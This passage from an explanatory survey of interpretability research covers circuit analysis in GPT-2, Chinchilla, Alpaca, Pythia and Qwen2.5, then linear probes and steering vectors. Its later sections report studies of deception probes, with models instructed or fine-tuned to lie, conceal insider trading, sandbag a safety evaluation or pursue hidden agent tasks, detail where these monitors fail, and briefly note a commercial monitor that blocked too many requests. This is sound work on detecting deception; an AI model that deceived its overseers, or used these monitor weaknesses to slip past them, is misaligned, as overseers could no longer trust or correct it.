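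Some heads behaved unexpectedly. The induction heads, which normally predict a repeated word, instead marked a name's position. When the team removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. The researchers suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test this.

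Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of a circuit, including faithfulness and minimality. Faithfulness measures whether the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model. When the team replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. Minimality measures whether every head in the circuit matters, and each one changed the result by at least 1%.

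Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when the researchers removed heads at random or by class, but failed when they searched for the most damaging combinations. In the worst case, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. Faithfulness was also a poor guide to completeness. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, matched the full model more closely than the 26-head circuit did, but did worse when the researchers removed random heads.

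The team used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model detects the wrong answer, "John", by its repetition, then repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should confuse it. After the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" caused no such increase. The researchers conceded that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

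The study left much of the computation unexplained. It did not analyse the neuron layers, although the model could not do the task with all but the first disabled. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, the mechanism seemed more complicated, because some of the heads that wrote directly to the output did not attend to the two names. Other researchers later measured the same circuit in larger models.

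Even so, the work was unusually detailed for its time. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

### A network that adds on a clock face

The toy model explained most fully is the small transformer for modular addition mentioned earlier. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 50 and 80 give 17. The network has 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters, calculated from the dimensions in the paper.

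The network places each number on a circle, as if on a clock face with 113 marks. For an input a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. It then combines the two inputs using a standard identity:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching identity gives sin(w(a+b)). The output layer uses this sine and the corresponding cosine to score each candidate answer c in proportion to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

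A single circle barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, because 14×8 is 112, almost a full turn of 113. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied therefore uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the one that is off by 8 scores about 1.4, because the five waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

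The explanation accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores. When the researchers kept only the five frequencies in the network's output, the loss fell by 70%, so the remaining parts had been adding noise. Removing any of the five raised the loss sharply. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas increased the loss by only 3%. These tests are stricter than those used on the indirect object circuit, because the researchers replaced the network's components with formulas rather than with averages of its own activations.

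Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers explain grokking, in which such networks first memorise their training examples and much later suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly. By tracking the five frequencies, they found that the general method had been growing since about the 1,400th pass through the data. The sudden improvement came after about 9,400 passes, as the network shed its memorised answers. The researchers still could not predict when it would come.

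It is doubtful how far this generalises. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) described the algorithm as completely understandable but noted that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that some transformers solve the same problem with a different method, nicknamed "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock". A full account of one network may therefore not describe another trained on the same task. Nanda and colleagues reported that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that larger models would need automated methods.

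### Automating the search for circuits

In 2023, Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect object circuit, and colleagues made the first prominent attempt to reduce this labour. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), treats a model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. The user supplies a set of prompts, a set of altered prompts and a threshold. Working backwards from the output, ACDC replaces the signal on one edge at a time with its value from an altered prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than the threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

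In GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to look for a circuit that other researchers had already mapped by hand. That circuit completes phrases such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the known circuit, and ACDC recovered all five of its component types.

The algorithm automates only one step, so a person still has to choose the task and the altered prompts, and then work out what the surviving heads do. It also misses redundant edges. If two edges do the same job, deleting one changes nothing, so ACDC drops it and keeps only the other. The backup name movers show that real models contain this kind of redundancy.

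Automated methods have also become harder to test on well-known circuits, because an AI agent may be remembering a circuit instead of discovering it. In an example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the indirect object circuit by citing published work, which it wrongly attributed to Anthropic.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that faithfulness scores change substantially with seemingly minor choices in how researchers remove the rest of the model. Researchers can remove whole heads or single connections, and can replace their outputs with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt. Miller and colleagues concluded that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

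In the indirect object study, Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three different names. If they had used sentences like the original, in which one name always appears twice, the averages would still have carried the information that a name is repeated. A circuit tested that way could leave out the heads that detect repetition and still seem to work. The 87% figure therefore describes the circuit under one kind of ablation and is not directly comparable with scores from studies that used another.

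This criticism does not refute the circuit, because two results do not depend on a faithfulness score. The S-inhibition experiment reversed the model's answer, and the effect of repeating "Mary" was a prediction about the intact model. The criticism does more to weaken claims that a circuit is nearly complete and rankings of automated methods whose scores differ by a few points.

Researchers have responded mainly by standardising the tests. Miller and colleagues released software that implements many kinds of ablation, so that others can check whether a result holds under different ones. Other groups trained small transformers to contain known circuits, so that discovery methods can be checked against them. In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues published a benchmark that compares methods on shared models and tasks. In 2026 Barez and colleagues proposed a common framework for evaluating claims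 about mechanisms along five dimensions, which suggests that the field had not yet agreed on one.

### The record on the five measures

The largest conventional language model of 2022 was Google's PaLM, released in April with 540 billion parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, announced the previous October, had 530 billion. The size gaps below exclude mixture-of-experts models, such as Google's GLaM with 1.2 trillion parameters.

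| Work | Time lag | Size gap | Coverage | Compute relative to training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, attention-only models | none; trained for the study | thousands or more | all heads, as tables too large to read in full | not reported | concepts for later circuit research |
| Olsson and colleagues, up to 13 billion parameters | months | about 40 | one mechanism; causal evidence only in small models | not reported; over 50,000 ablations | account of a sudden change in training |
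| Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 3 years 9 months | about 4,400 | one task; 26 of 144 heads | well under 1%, by a rough estimate | misleading sentences; test case for later methods |
| Nanda and colleagues, modular addition | none; trained for the study | about 2.4 million | 95% of variance in output scores | not reported | explanation of grokking |

The estimate for GPT-2 small assumes four passes for each of the model's 144 heads on each of 200 sentence pairs, or about 115,000 passes per round of path patching. At 20 tokens a sentence, that is about 2 million tokens, while the model was trained on billions. Computing power therefore did not keep Wang and colleagues on a small model. Neither did access to larger ones, at least from mid-2022, when BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, came out. They were limited by the time of people who could work out what each head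 did.

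## Circuit analysis repeated on larger language models

Wang and colleagues mapped the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same methods would work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads that DeepMind introduced in March 2022. Such attempts remain rare. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of how circuits vary with their inputs, cites the Chinchilla work as its only example of circuit analysis on a larger model.

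### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues chose a task that smaller models in the Chinchilla family could not do, which was answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The benchmark has about 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting. Chinchilla gave the correct letter 68% of the time, while the family's 7-billion-parameter model did so 26% of the time, close to guessing. The smaller model's score rose to 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers, so part of its weakness was in turning an answer into a letter. The researchers studied only that ability, on six topics where Chinchilla did well, and did not examine how the model knows which answer is right.

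They began with logit attribution, which calculates how much each head or neuron layer adds to the score of each letter. This works because the residual stream is a sum of these components' outputs, which the model rescales and multiplies by a matrix to get its final scores. If a head adds 0.1 to A, 0.7 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.3 to D, the average is 0.3, so the head's net contribution to B is 0.4. One pass through the network gives these numbers for every component, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each.

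Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 neuron layers) supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter. When the researchers patched in the outputs of all 45 from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. They then used attention patterns to identify "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Because these heads attend to the letters and not to the answers' text, the researchers searched further back and found heads that carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt.

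All three techniques therefore transferred to a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. Working out what information the heads use was harder. The team could compress each correct-letter head's queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. In that space the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron, which suggested that the heads pick out "the Nth item in a list". If so, they should work just as well with other labels. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, they seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla itself did badly on that version.

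Other results remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them, possibly because later layers compensated. Some heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer was correct. The team called its results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". It also described the work as labour-intensive and recommended automating it.

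### Testing a proposed algorithm in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the opposite approach, writing down simple algorithms that would solve a task and then searching for their variables inside the network. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The task was to say whether a price fell within a given range, which Alpaca did correctly 85% of the time.

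One candidate algorithm uses two true-or-false variables, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. For a range of $1.30 to $8.55, a price of $9.50 makes the first true and the second false, so the answer is no. A price of $3.50 makes both true, so the answer is yes. If the network stores the second variable somewhere, copying it from the $3.50 run into the $9.50 run should change the answer to yes.

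Because a network may spread a variable over thousands of numbers, the Boundless DAS method learns a rotation of the residual stream, which gives its 4,096 numbers a new set of axes. The method swaps the values on some of those axes. Training adjusts the rotation and the number of axes for each variable until the swaps change Alpaca's answers as the algorithm predicts.

The two-variable algorithm predicted the outcome of up to 86% of swaps, and a version that tracked only the lower bound predicted 90%. Two other algorithms, one of which compared the price with the midpoint of the range, reached 70% and 72%. Because a search this flexible could find a match by chance, Wu and colleagues also ran it on a LLaMA model with random weights. It scored up to 69% there, about as well as always guessing the most common answer, but 0% on new prompts. In Alpaca, a rotation learned on one price range scored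 94% on that range and 95% on another.

This is better evidence of generalisation than the Chinchilla study obtained, but on a simpler task. The method locates the results of the two comparisons without explaining how the network compares two prices, and it can test only algorithms that somebody has thought of. It does scale well in one respect, the size of its rotation matrix. For Alpaca, the matrix has 16.8 million entries, the square of the residual stream's width. For Kimi K3 it would have about 51 million, only three times as many, although Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as Alpaca.

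### Circuits across sizes, seeds and model families

Chinchilla and Alpaca are single models, so neither study could measure how a circuit changes with size. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuits behind four simple tasks, including the indirect object task, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia is an open family of models trained on the same data at many sizes. They used an automated method that estimates the importance of every connection from a fixed number of passes through the model, then kept the smallest circuit that preserved 80% of the model's performance.

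The algorithm for the indirect object task stayed much the same across model sizes and throughout training, even when individual heads changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name mover head appeared after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped copying names at 30 billion, but the model's performance held up. That model also lacked the duplicate-token heads that the larger ones used. Heads that lower the score of a name hurt GPT-2 small on this task but helped the Pythia models, because there they suppressed the wrong name.

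The number of components in a circuit grew with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because it would have taken too much compute, so the trend covers only the smaller models in the family.

Some individual heads also become more distinct as models grow. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied previous-token heads, whose output induction heads use, in Pythia models from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each model had nine versions trained from different random starting points. The heads appeared after roughly 2 billion training tokens at every size, but in larger models they appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak. Their location in the network was much less predictable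 than their timing, even between models that differed only in their random start. Trott measured attention patterns rather than the heads' effect on predictions, so the study could run on a laptop.

Circuits vary more between model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested four tasks on three models with about 1 billion active parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, a mixture of experts. On the indirect object task, accuracy suffered most from removing previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Removing the name movers from Pythia improved its accuracy by 7 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the importance of name movers in the study by Tigges and colleagues. The two studies chose and removed heads differently, which may explain some of the conflict. Xu's prompts may also contribute, because GPT-2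 small preferred the correct name on only 57% of them, against 99.3% in the original study of the task.

### Grouped query attention and the 80% test

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, proposed that the design of the attention layer is a better predictor of how spread out a circuit is than the size of the model. The study compared three Pythia models with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped query attention.

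While generating text, a model with standard attention keeps every head's keys and values for all earlier tokens in memory. Grouped query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. With h query heads and g KV heads, each group has r = h/g query heads, and query head i uses KV head ⌊i/r⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 KV heads per layer, so r is 6, with query heads 0 to 5 sharing KV head 0 and heads 6 to 11 sharing KV head 1. Each query head still has its own attention pattern, but the six heads in a group copy from the same values.

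Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, most important first, and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance. The study used three tasks: the indirect object task, induction on random repeated tokens, and recall of facts such as the capital of France. For fact recall, it tested each model both on all the facts that model could recall and on only those that every model in its family could recall.

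| Model | Query heads silenced per removal | Indirect object | Induction | Facts, own set | Facts, shared set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The two larger Pythia models lost induction after 22 and 28 removals, while the Qwen2.5 models lost it after 2 to 6, even at 7 billion parameters. For facts, the most important Qwen2.5 heads stayed the same across the sets of facts Venkatesh used, while Pythia's changed. Venkatesh concluded that grouped query attention makes large models easier to study and that, because most leading models use it or something similar, circuit analysis may work better on deployed models than people assume.

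The study also reports a sudden transition in factual recall. The most important heads are at layer 4 in Qwen2.5-0.5B but at layer 0 in the two larger models. Three models are too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. The text is also inconsistent about the number of removals for the smallest model, giving it as both one and eight.

### What a low head count measures

The first column of the table, which follows from the models' head counts, changes the comparison because removing one KV head silences a whole group of query heads. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five top-scoring heads for the indirect object task all belong to a single group, so they are one removal counted five times. Measured in query heads, the Qwen2.5 models lost 6 or 7 on that task and the Pythia models 2 to 5, which reverses the order. For induction, six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could silence anywhere from 6 to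 36 query heads, depending on how many groups they fall in. On shared facts, the Qwen2.5 models still lost fewer query heads than the Pythia models, 6 or 7 against 50 or more.

The indirect object results also start from a weak baseline, and a small preference is easy to eliminate. Pythia-1.4B's logit difference was 0.41, so the model gave the correct name only 1.5 times the probability of the wrong one. On Xu's prompts, a Pythia model of similar size had a difference of 4.0, or a ratio of about 55.

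A more basic problem is that the damage occurs in layer 0, which processes the input first and which every later layer depends on. In both of the larger Qwen2.5 models, the group that broke the indirect object task is in this layer, and the same group broke factual recall. Xu measured the effect of removing layer-0 heads on a task that continues sequences such as days of the week. Removing the five that looked most relevant lowered OLMo's accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, but removing five others at random lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Venkatesh's control was a random head from a middle layer, so it can't rule out that removing layer-0 heads disrupts the whole model, which wouldn't explain how the model does either task.

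*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identifies circuits for six tasks in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, all of which use grouped query attention. With one automated method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons varied from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up a median of only about 4% of each example's circuit.

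Venkatesh's data do support the more modest claim that circuits do not steadily spread out as models grow. Among the Pythia models, the number of removals falls with size on the models' own sets of facts and has no clear trend on the indirect object task. The growth that Tigges and colleagues found is compatible with this, since a network can depend on hundreds of components and still fail when it loses one. They counted the components a model needs to keep most of its performance, while Venkatesh counted the heads that must be removed to destroy most of it.

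### Separating size from architecture

Venkatesh acknowledges that the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as in attention, and that only matched models could isolate the cause. The factual prompts also differed, with unfinished sentences for Pythia and questions with answers for Qwen2.5. Xu's comparison of OLMo and OLMoE comes closer to a controlled test because the two were trained on similar data, but OLMoE has seven times as many parameters in total.

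A proper experiment would train models with and without grouped-query attention at several sizes, on identical data, with several random starts for each. If architecture is what matters, the grouped models should need fewer removals at every size. If size matters, the number of removals should rise with size in both designs. The experiment could use three sizes matching the Pythia models, two designs and three random starts, with each model trained on Pythia's 300 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this would take about 9 × 10²² operations. That is roughly 30% of GPT-3's training compute, too much for most university groups but modest for a large company. Converting existing models would take less compute. Developers can turn a standard model into a grouped one with a little further training, although the converted model might keep circuits it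 had formed earlier.

Researchers would also have to change their measurements by counting removals in query heads, comparing each removal with others from the same layer, and checking whether it damages unrelated tasks. Even then, the experiment would only show which models are easier to break with a few removals. Testing an explanation requires making predictions about new inputs, as the Chinchilla team did for random letters and the Alpaca team did for new price ranges.

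### The record on the five measures

| Work | Time lag | Size gap | Coverage | Compute relative to training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues, Chinchilla | 16 months | about 8 | last steps of one task | not reported | case for automating circuit analysis |
| Wu and colleagues, Alpaca | 2 months | about 80 | two variables in one task | not reported | public software |
| Tigges and colleagues, Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters | about 15 months | about 190 | four tasks | not reported; too costly for the two largest models | evidence for studying small models |
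| Trott, Pythia up to 410 million | about 2.5 years | about 2,400 | one attention pattern | negligible; ran on a laptop | framework for comparing circuits |
| Venkatesh, Pythia and Qwen2.5 up to 7 billion | 20 months for Qwen2.5, 3 years for Pythia | about 140 | location of damage in three tasks | well under 0.01%, by a rough estimate | advice on which models to study |

The gaps for 2023 and 2024 use PaLM's 540 billion parameters, again leaving out mixtures of experts. By 2025 the largest open models were mixtures of experts, so the last two rows use 1 trillion parameters. The compute estimate for Venkatesh's study is based on Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Testing each head on 20 sentences of about 20 tokens takes about 400,000 tokens. Testing each head on all 357 facts the model knew would still take only a few million tokens, compared with 300 billion in training.

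## Probes and steering vectors in large models

The circuit studies needed people to work out what each component did, and that work did not shrink as models grew. Probes and steering vectors avoid it because they have a more modest goal. A researcher picks a concept, finds a direction in the residual stream associated with it, and then either measures the activations along that direction or shifts them along it.

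### A linear probe

A linear probe takes the activations h at one layer and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The constant b shifts this sum, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the shifted sum into a probability.

Suppose a probe for French in the toy model from the first section has w = (0.5, −2) and b = −1. For a French word with the stream (2.5, −1), the sum is 1.25 + 2 − 1 = 2.25, so p is 0.90. For an English word with the stream (1.5, 1), the sum is −2.25 and p is 0.10. Training adjusts w and b to raise p on examples labelled French and lower it on the others, while the model stays fixed.

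Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To use the probe as an alarm, someone must also choose a threshold score, which determines the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that trigger the alarm.

### A steering vector

A steering vector is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts:

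v = mean(h on set A) − mean(h on set B)

While the model runs, the researcher replaces h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and the later layers compute from the altered stream.

Suppose two French words have the streams (2.5, −1) and (1.5, −2), which average (2, −1.5), and two English words have (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 2), which average (1, 1.5). Then v, the French average minus the English average, is (1, −3). Adding half of v to the first English word gives (2, −0.5), and the French probe's output rises from 0.10 to 0.73. Whether the model now continues in French depends on whether its later layers use that direction, which the probe alone can't show.

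Each set can be as small as one prompt. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used one prompt on each side and found that steering worked best in the middle layers. Set B can also be ordinary text. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracted the average activation over a sample of training data, which removes whatever activations on all text have in common.

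### Why model size hardly affects the cost

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, so a linear probe for it has 1,601 parameters. A probe for Kimi K3 would have 7,169. Kimi K3 has about 1,900 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, but its probe would be only about 4.5 times as large.

Running the probe takes even less computation, because the model has already computed the activations. For Kimi K3, it would add about 14,000 operations per token to the roughly 200 billion needed for the model's 104 billion active parameters. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that this can double the computation if the second model is about as capable as the first. A steering vector takes one addition per number in the stream.

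Probes take little memory and compute only because the stream is narrow. Early layers of the image classifier Inception v3 have a few million activations, and Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that one probe there could take up several gigabytes, more than the whole classifier, so they had to discard or pool activations first.

### From image classifiers to 70 billion parameters

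Alain and Bengio introduced probes as a general tool, comparing them to thermometers placed throughout a network. They trained a separate probe at each of many layers of the image classifier ResNet-50 to predict an image's class. The probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on raw pixels to 31% after the last block. ResNet-50 and Inception v3, which they also probed, were both less than a year old at the time.

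Language researchers were doing similar work. According to Barez and colleagues, studies between 2016 and 2019 tested whether grammatical categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, research on its internals grew enough to get its own name, BERTology. The main doubt about probes is that they can memorise labels, in which case their success is little evidence about the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising.

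Interest then moved from grammar to truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) found a direction for truth without any labels. The method answers each question with both "Yes" and "No" and trains a probe whose two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, should add up to one. It minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises indecision. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that always gives 0.5 is perfectly consistent but has a loss of 0.25.

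In October 2023, *The Geometry of Truth* reported that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements along a line, and that the difference between the average activations for true and false statements finds this line better than other linear probes do. The same month, *Representation Engineering*, by Zou, Phan and colleagues, also looked for linear directions, in Llama 2 Chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. They paired up examples, took the differences in activations and extracted the direction along which these varied most. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough.

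One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers got 30% accuracy by choosing the answer that the 70-billion-parameter model gave the highest probability, and 66% to 70% by choosing the answer that scored highest along the truth direction. The model evidently contained information about the right answer that its usual output did not reflect.

| Date | Probes and steering | Circuits |
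|---|---|---|
| 2016 | image classifiers under a year old | – |
| 2018–2020 | BERT, up to 340 million parameters | curve detectors in InceptionV1, 6.8 million parameters |
| late 2022 | truth directions without labels | one task in GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters |
| 2023 | many concepts in Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, 3 months after release | last steps of one task in Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters, 16 months after release |

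Zou and colleagues argued that circuits probably cannot fully explain a neural network even in principle, since some networks keep working when researchers remove entire layers. That inference is too strong, because a circuit can include redundant parts. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small includes backup name movers, which help the model keep working when other parts are removed. Redundancy does make circuits harder to map, which is a good enough reason to want a method that does not require mapping them.

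### Apollo Research's deception probes

In February 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used a probe to look for deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They adapted their training data from Zou and colleagues. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
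2. Instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and insert the same statement as its reply in both cases.
3. Drop the last five tokens, so that the reply breaks off before it becomes true or false.
4. Train a linear probe on the remaining tokens to tell which instruction the model received.

The probe therefore learns from the model's state under an instruction to deceive, not from actual lies. It still transferred to scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, with AUROCs above 0.96. Apollo also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%.

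Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, but it matters for monitoring. If 100 of a million conversations were deceptive, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of the deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

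The probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and a follow-up study by Avi Parrack and colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe for Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model, it performed poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. On one set, in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it could otherwise state correctly, its AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing.

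They then trained 2,000 variants and found that the wording of the two instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance. The choice of layer and the choice of facts each accounted for under 3%. The best single wording raised the average to 0.721, and using a different wording for each set raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is an upper limit, because the researchers picked each wording after seeing the results. A company looking for a specific kind of deception could come closer to 0.797 than one that wants a universal detector.

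Lies that a model has learned to tell in training are a harder test for probes. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter models to hold a hidden belief, such as that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. They checked that the models held the belief by reading their written reasoning. Apollo's probe did about as well as guessing on these models, although it had done well when the same models lied on instruction.

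Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers testing deception detectors lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so automatically, without aiming to mislead her. A model playing a dishonest character may just be following instructions. A detector's score on such examples, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect a model that deceives for its own ends.

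### Probes that detect a correlate

If honest answers in the training data also tend to be obedient or likely, a probe can learn obedience or likelihood and still score well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) quantifies this problem for probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions. Suppose the model lies in a fraction d₁ of cases under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, the instruction label matches the model's actual behavior in a fraction ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂] of cases. If d₁ is 5% and d₂ is 60%, then 22.5% of the labels are wrong.

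von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, set truth against such correlates on Llama 3.3 70B. In one test the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets and a false one in square brackets, so the false answer is the obedient one. Another test uses 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, who deny established facts. The researchers first scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it, then placed the true and false answers under the same persona prompt.

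| Probe (AUROC) | Personas, separate prompts | Personas, same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Apollo, role-play stories | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Apollo, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score well below 0.5 means the probe ranks the answers in the wrong order. Apollo's instruction probe scored reasonably well until both answers shared a prompt, which suggests it had been detecting the prompt. Its score of 0.17 on the last test suggests it was also tracking obedience.

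The bottom row shows that better training data can fix much of this problem. Von Klinski and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on simple facts, but added questions that the model was instructed to answer falsely, so that obeying no longer meant telling the truth. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove that confusion. The improvement on personas is better evidence, because the probe never trained on them. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe from Cooney and colleagues passed the tests for correlates almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on the shared persona prompts.

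Training probes on broader data also helps. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth did badly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, while a probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) went furthest, with 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the team varied the honesty of the original answer and of the reply to that question separately, so that a probe could not predict one from the other.

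They tested the probes on AI agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. In simulated workplaces, their best probe for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agents' actions. The probe also needed far less compute. The comparison left out commercial monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5, which blocked too many requests. In another test, two models gave identical denials of having a particular goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. A monitor given only the text cannot tell them apart, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

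This is the best evidence so far against the claim that probes fail on models trained to lie, although most of the transcripts are artificial. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases at a low false positive rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by tool-using agents reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

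Kramár and colleagues built probes for their company's own product, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work and ordinary coding. Unlike with deception, however, experts can label examples without knowing what the model believes.

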